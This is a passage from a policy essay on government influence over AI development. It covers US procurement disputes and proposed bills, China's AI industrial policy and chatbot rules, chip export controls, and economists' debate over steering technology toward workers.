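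The commitments are also less voluntary than they sound. Emil Michael, who sits on the task force that oversees them, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Export controls could hurt an AI company that sells worldwide much more than a canceled Pentagon contract. So far Michael has only threatened to use these powers, and the dispute with Anthropic suggests that some companies will resist such threats and that courts may limit what officials can do.

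Members of Congress had made three major proposals for stronger powers by December 4, 2026, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which none of the purchases or agreements so far has allowed.

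### China

The usual description of China's industrial policy emphasizes self-sufficiency, a few favored companies and the military. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared this description with China's AI policy in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (2022) and found that none of the three fitted AI very well.

In industries such as aircraft, Chinese planners often back two or three companies. In AI, the science ministry named a "national team" of four companies in 2017 and made each responsible for a shared platform in one area. By August 2019 the team had grown to fifteen. Companies could then apply to join by choosing an area to invest in. Members also competed in one another's areas, so the ministry was largely encouraging work that companies wanted to do anyway.

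The Chinese government had less success moving programmers to Chinese software. It promoted a domestic alternative to GitHub, the American site where developers share code, but most Chinese developers still preferred GitHub. In a 2021 survey of 1,578 students and researchers in computer vision, over 70 percent of those working in the field used PyTorch, a tool Facebook developed. Only 6.5 percent had used any Chinese equivalent.

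Ding also found that the military had played only a limited part, and he argues more generally that a general-purpose technology doesn't need military demand. He gives electricity as an example. The US Army used direct current in its coastal forts until about 1898, then switched to alternating current because civilian power companies were using it and separate systems cost too much. This is a counterexample to Ruttan, who left electricity out of his six cases, but it doesn't show that the military was unimportant in the cases he did choose.

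In Ding's account, the Chinese government influenced the direction of AI most clearly in facial recognition. The police and other agencies bought a great deal of it, and a study he cites of 1,095 facial recognition companies found that access to government data was crucial to their progress. By 2020, though, many computer vision companies were trying to depend less on surveillance contracts and sell more to banks and shops.

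Ding was writing just as ChatGPT appeared. Since then, the Chinese government has told companies in some detail how their chatbots should behave. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and in February 2024 a government standards committee explained how to test for this. A company should keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of those used in a test. The company should also keep a list of questions that the model ought to answer, and the model should refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

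These rules have changed the models themselves. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users soon found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The government got this by controlling access to the Chinese market, without needing to be a large customer. But R1 was free to download and modify, and within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer such questions. The rules also cover only what a model will say, so they did not stop DeepSeek from making R1 very good at mathematics and programming, which the government wanted as much as the company did.

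### Chips and algorithms

Export controls on chips have affected engineering more visibly than anything the American government has done as a buyer of AI. Under a rule of October 2022, companies needed a license to sell China any chip that reached two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with 312 × 16, or 4,992, on the first and exactly 600 on the second.

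Nvidia designed chips for China that met the wording of each rule while keeping as much of their value as it could. It kept the A100's speed, reduced its data rate to 400, and sold it in China as the A800. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. In October 2023 the government dropped the data rate from the rule, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the first measure, just below a new limit of 2,400 and only 15 percent of the H100's score. But the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, which made it well suited to running trained models.

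The controls also affected how Chinese engineers designed models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Because data moved between these chips more slowly than between H100s, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and they limited how many machines could process each piece of text. American companies also want efficient training, so they might have developed similar methods, but DeepSeek had a stronger reason to develop them first.

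Washington had instead intended the export controls to hold back Chinese AI. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones, possibly in part because of the controls. Smuggling has weakened the controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips. The government has also changed its policy several times. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed that August to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and announced in December that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for a 25 percent share.

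How much a government can achieve through chips depends on how much of AI's progress comes from using more of them. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. This is one company's account, but only the developers know these figures for certain. It is also in tension with Anthropic's lobbying, since Amodei has long argued for strict limits on chip sales to China.

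If Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips delays a capability more than it prevents it. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of g each year. A developer with 1/k of the leader's computing power can then match the leader's current model after

t = ln k / ln g

years. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that g is about 6. With a tenth of the computing power, the delay would be ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. This assumes that the developer gets the new algorithms as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would lengthen the delay, and so would a shortage of chips for experiments, since researchers need them to find and test new methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies also need chips to run their models for users, so the controls can limit how widely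 a country uses AI even after its researchers have caught up.

Kaplan's figures are also a problem for laws that use training computation to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the threshold, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

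## The dispute over whether governments can steer AI

Economists mostly agree that firms do too little research and that governments should pay for more, but they disagree about whether firms also do the wrong kind. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks that they often do, that AI is an example, and that a government can correct the mistake without knowing which technology will succeed. His critics answer that nobody can tell in advance what a new kind of AI will do to jobs, and that officials who try to guide it may close off uses nobody has thought of yet.

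### Acemoglu and the example of energy

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) doubts that officials can pick winners and disagrees with Mazzucato's view that the state can innovate as well as private firms. He would leave experimentation to companies and scientists. But companies follow profits, so they invest too much in a technology if part of its cost falls on other people or if it earns an unusually high markup.

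His model has two technologies that do similar work, such as combustion engines and electric motors. If markups are equal and only the second technology does harm, then

n* / n = (1 − τ)^[σ / (1 − δσ)]

where n is the market's ratio of the second technology to the first, and n* is the ratio that would be best for society. The harm, τ, is a fraction of what the second technology adds to output. σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures path dependence, meaning how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier.

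For automation, Acemoglu puts τ at about 0.07. He bases this on estimates of how many jobs industrial robots eliminate and on the pay cut of about 15 percent that workers typically take after losing a job. The pay cut suggests that the old job was worth more to them than their next best option, and an employer who automates the job doesn't bear that loss. Suppose σ is 2. Without path dependence, the best ratio of automation to other technology is 0.93², or 86 percent of the market's ratio. If δ is 0.25, it is 0.93⁴, or 75 percent, so path dependence can turn a small harm into a large distortion. The result also depends heavily on τ. If only half of workers have a job that pays more than their next best option, τ is 0.03 and the best ratio rises from 75 to 89 percent of the market's.

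His best evidence that policy can redirect invention comes from energy. A study of car patents in 80 countries found that when taxes raised fuel prices, firms patented more hybrid and electric technology and less combustion-engine technology. Another study used Sears catalogs from 1957 to 1993 to track air conditioners and water heaters. When energy prices rose, the models on sale became more efficient, but the overall rate of technological change did not clearly increase. Such a change in direction without a measurable change in rate is rare in the history of military technology.

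The effect can also reverse. Green patenting surged while natural gas was expensive and declined when the American shale boom made gas cheap. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and clean energy, asks why economies stay locked in to carbon if policy can redirect innovation. Acemoglu attributes this partly to path dependence. Engineers know more about the old technology, so he wants research subsidies for the new one as well as a carbon tax.

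He would subsidize AI that helps workers, much as the government helped start the renewable energy industry, according to MIT Better World's *Worker, Meet Machine*. He has also cited the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, as an example of a policy that directs innovation, Tony Ditta reports. Congress cut back many of that law's tax credits in July 2025, which shows how hard it is to keep such a policy in place long enough for engineers to rely on it.

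Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, propose nine policies, starting with health care and education. The United States spends about 18 percent of its national income on health care and 6 percent on education. Governments pay for close to half of the health care and most of the schooling, so their share of purchases in these industries is something like the Pentagon's once was in chips. For example, Medicare could pay more for a nurse who works with an AI system, which would give hospitals a reason to ask for such systems.

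### Steering when taxes and benefits fall short

Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that influencing which technologies firms choose can help raise workers' incomes when redistribution is difficult, because the choice changes how much labor firms want and what they will pay for it. They agree that if a government could move money between people at no cost, it would be best to let firms choose the most productive technology, then tax the winners and pay the losers. But real taxes and benefits waste some of the money, and voters may not support large transfers.

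The argument depends on a small initial push reducing output very little, which is true if firms have already chosen the technology that produces the most. That push can still shift income noticeably. Suppose an economy produces $100 − a², where a is how far the government pushes technology away from what firms would choose, and workers receive (60 + 2a) percent of output.

| Push (a) | Output | Workers | Owners | Output lost per dollar taken from owners |
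|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $60.00 | $40.00 | – |
| 0.5 | $99.75 | $60.85 | $38.90 | 23 cents |
| 1 | $99.00 | $61.38 | $37.62 | 42 cents |
| 2 | $96.00 | $61.44 | $34.56 | 74 cents |

If taxes and benefits waste 30 cents of every dollar, the government does better to steer a little, to 0.5, than to rely on transfers alone. Steering to 2 would be foolish, since workers gain only 6 cents more than at 1 and output falls by another $3. Steering is therefore worth more where the safety net works badly, as Korinek and Stiglitz also find in the 2026 version of their paper. In that version, they also find that as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink past a certain point, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

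Governments also have a hard time knowing which technologies to encourage. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers and machines need each other, a planner who wants higher wages should usually favor technology that improves machines over technology that makes workers more productive. If every truck needs a driver, a tool that lets one person drive two trucks halves the number of drivers needed for the same fleet. If trucks get cheaper instead, companies buy more of them and compete for drivers. A subsidy meant to help workers by making them more productive could therefore lower their wages. To set the ideal tax on a technology, officials would have to know how it changes the earnings of each group of workers and owners, and how badly each group needs the money.

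Korinek's practical proposals are less demanding. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he suggests lower taxes on labor, more say for workers in what their employers adopt, and a requirement that applicants for public research money assess how their work might affect jobs.

### What officials can't foresee

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues that officials can't expect to foresee the uses of AI when inventors can't foresee the uses of their own machines. Its example is the laser, whose inventor, Theodore Maiman, told the *New York Times* in 1964 that it was "a solution seeking a problem".

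The essay focuses on what Acemoglu calls "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. To identify such a technology in advance, officials would have to predict whether it will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise productivity, and whether jobs will appear at the firm's suppliers or customers. They would also have to guess which later inventions might build on it.

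Automatic telephone switches look like a case where the government was right to stay out. They put many American operators out of work, and those who found other jobs often earned less, though later groups of young women found work elsewhere. EIG points out that the switches led to today's digital ones. The limits of mechanical switches also led Bell Labs toward the transistor, which strengthens EIG's case. If the government had protected the operators, it might have removed one of the reasons for inventing the transistor.

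But Acemoglu proposes a tax on a measured harm rather than a ban on switches, which would leave firms free to find uses that no official has imagined. The energy example fits AI poorly because such a tax requires measuring the harm. A government can calculate the carbon in a liter of fuel, but nobody has a comparable number for a chatbot, and Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 comes from industrial robots.

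In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans makes a similar objection. Economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because nobody was paying for the pollution, and Gans thinks Acemoglu and his co-authors never clearly identify an equivalent for AI. He also finds their definition of pro-worker AI confused. They want AI to make workers more capable and their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Teaching everyone to read took away literate people's advantage, but hardly anyone would call universal education bad for workers.

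Acemoglu and colleagues name one possible market failure. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can profit by making them replaceable, even if the firm then produces less overall. Economists could test this claim for AI, as they have for other kinds of automation. The American tax code already favors spending on machines over hiring people, and the government could reduce that difference without predicting anything about AI.

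EIG's other main worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A few large companies know far more about AI than regulators do, so they could help write rules that keep out smaller competitors. AT&T's history partly supports this worry. The Pentagon lobbied to protect the company, but the 1956 settlement still opened its patents to start-ups. Capture is also easier when the goal is vague, and "pro-worker" is a vaguer standard than a tax rate.

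### Funding and directing

EIG accepts that the US government played a pivotal role in the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines. But it argues that such support differs from trying to direct AI, because research grants do not depend on how a technology will fare in the market and program officers do not ask how it will affect demand for labor.

The distinction is hard to maintain. EIG itself mentions in a footnote that the National Science Foundation sets strategic priorities. Any agency that can't fund everything has to favor some fields. Wartime contracts helped shift American invention toward electronics for decades, and the Air Force even scores each proposal in its small-business contests on its commercial prospects. EIG is probably right that officials seldom consider labor demand, but Korinek wants to change that.

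How narrowly the funder describes the result seems to matter more. An earlier version of the Air Force study found that open contests worked better than ones that specified a product, and Acemoglu cites it as a reason to distrust top-down research. So he and EIG agree on this point.

EIG's distinction would be stronger if it compared what happens when officials are wrong. A bad grant wastes money and some researchers' time but leaves others free to pursue the ideas it passed over, whereas a bad prohibition can block a technology for everyone. The ban on supersonic flight over land did so for half a century. Waiting for better information also has a drawback, which Vermeer describes as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to see, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change.

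### Who has the leverage

Even a government that knew what it wanted from AI would need a way to get it. Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, models how the state, firms and researchers cooperate and conflict throughout the life of a technology that matters for both the economy and national security. Each group has its own goals, resources and constraints, and the balance of power shifts as these change. Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

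Leung predicted that AI companies would face more pressure to serve national defense, that some would sell to the state willingly while others would end up in public disputes, and that the government would use tools such as export controls. All of this has happened. She also expected researchers to lose political influence, but it is less clear whether they have. In 2026 hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and OpenAI soon amended its own Pentagon agreement. Users were boycotting OpenAI at the same time, so pressure from employees may not have been the only reason for the change.

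Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies to ask what makes one governable.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that a government can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

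Vermeer thinks an international system like the one for nuclear material might suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on things inspectors can count. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but easy to build, and there he prefers genetic engineering to encryption as a model.

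In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and government officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer thinks the pause worked because a small group of researchers agreed on a narrow question of safety. Later appeals for restraint in editing human embryos did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and AI developers ignored a 2023 call for a pause.

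AI fits more than one column of the table. It resembles nuclear technology in that advanced chips are physical and hard to make. But algorithms keep improving, so controls on chips could restrict the newest capabilities and fail to restrict those same capabilities a few years later.

### Government by contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic started another argument about whether procurement should govern military AI at all. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls procurement a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change it privately, while a statute applies to everyone and follows a public debate. OpenAI's amended agreement says that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" may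 allow surveillance as a by-product of another task.

Enforcement is also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to what the government is doing usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Many AI deals are reportedly more flexible agreements outside the ordinary rules, which give a company only the remedies it negotiated. If a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its own product, another contract may apply. Technical controls could stop a forbidden use before it happens, and OpenAI says it has kept such controls. But Hegseth's January order also told the Pentagon to use models without restrictions that might limit lawful military work, and it is unclear what happens if the order and the controls conflict.

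Others see more promise in procurement. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a government can turn its legal and policy aims into technical requirements, and so influence a system's design before anyone uses it. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's requirements can spread well beyond the military. The agency that buys for civilian departments has proposed its own "any lawful" purpose clause.

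These arguments are compatible. Tillipman asks who should make the rules and whether anyone can enforce them, while the Lieber Institute asks whether requirements can change a design. Minuteman II showed that they can, at least when the military is the main customer. The military is still the main customer for targeting systems and autonomous weapons, but government purchases are a tiny share of sales of general-purpose models.

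### Public laboratories and public ownership

A government that can't get what it wants from companies could build AI itself. The mildest proposals would only provide computers. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource for researchers outside the big companies, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later. Like DARPA's chip fabrication service, the resource would let more people pursue their own research directions.

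In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with open training data and training methods. Its developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and respected website owners' requests to keep their material out. A public laboratory can evidently make different choices from a company. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, so most users had little reason to switch.

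The main obstacles to a stronger public model may be hiring researchers, paying for the experiments that come before the final training run, and learning methods that companies keep secret, rather than the cost of the final run itself. Suppose that run takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 70 million hours to do that. At $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, which many governments could afford.

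Some people want a much larger state project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in March 2025 that rival countries might sabotage such a project rather than let the United States finish first.

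Nuclear technology is the nearest American precedent for outright nationalization. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and of the related technical information. Some officials expected the American monopoly on nuclear weapons to last indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Vermeer thinks sole control of frontier AI could prove just as unrealistic. Government ownership of AI would end disputes with companies over terms of use, but Acemoglu's argument offers little support for it, because it would give officials the task he wants to leave to competing firms.

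In 2026 the US government came closer to commandeering a product than to taking over a company. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep using it until it had a replacement.

Partial ownership is a milder idea and can serve different purposes. Korinek mentions public stakes in AI companies as a way to share their profits if wages stop providing most people with an income. Sharing profits requires no control over what the companies build, and the government's stake in Intel gave it very little control. A public owner that does take control may choose badly, as Britain and France did with Concorde.

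### What each side means by direction

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine different AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives step-by-step instructions so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and practice on realistic cases. A tax or subsidy might well lead airlines to choose the second, but both tools could run on the same model. They acknowledge that pro-worker AI is not a fundamentally different technology. They compare an assistant for cleaning workers with disabilities to the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little except in what their owners want from them.

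The energy example may therefore overstate how much governments can steer AI. A carbon tax led engineers to develop different engines, whereas a subsidy for AI assistants could change which products companies sell without changing the models' capabilities. That would still be steering, since a technology's direction includes its uses, but it would not keep a dangerous capability from being developed. Vermeer's nuclear comparison is about preventing such development, while Tillipman's article is about what a government may do with a capability that already exists.

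The dispute is also about facts. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, partly because it makes mistakes that a human expert can catch, and they doubt that AI with general human abilities is close. Their view becomes less persuasive as AI systems finish longer jobs on their own, as they already do in programming. If a system can do the whole job reliably and cheaply, a subsidy for human help has to grow every year to make up the difference in cost. Korinek and Stiglitz would turn to redistribution at roughly that point.

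More data would not settle the rest of the dispute. In *The AI road not taken*, Acemoglu calls it a fantasy to build shared prosperity mainly on redistribution, because he thinks people need good jobs for a sense of purpose and that democracy may not work without them. EIG worries more about losing future inventions and would rather help displaced workers find new jobs. Two people could accept every estimate in the table of pushes above and still disagree about how much output to give up.

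People also disagree about whose losses to count. Acemoglu estimates the harm from fossil fuels at 0.13 if he counts only damage in the United States, and at 0.94 if he counts damage worldwide. An American tax on automation would raise the same question about call center workers in Colombia or the Philippines, whose jobs may depend on what American companies automate.
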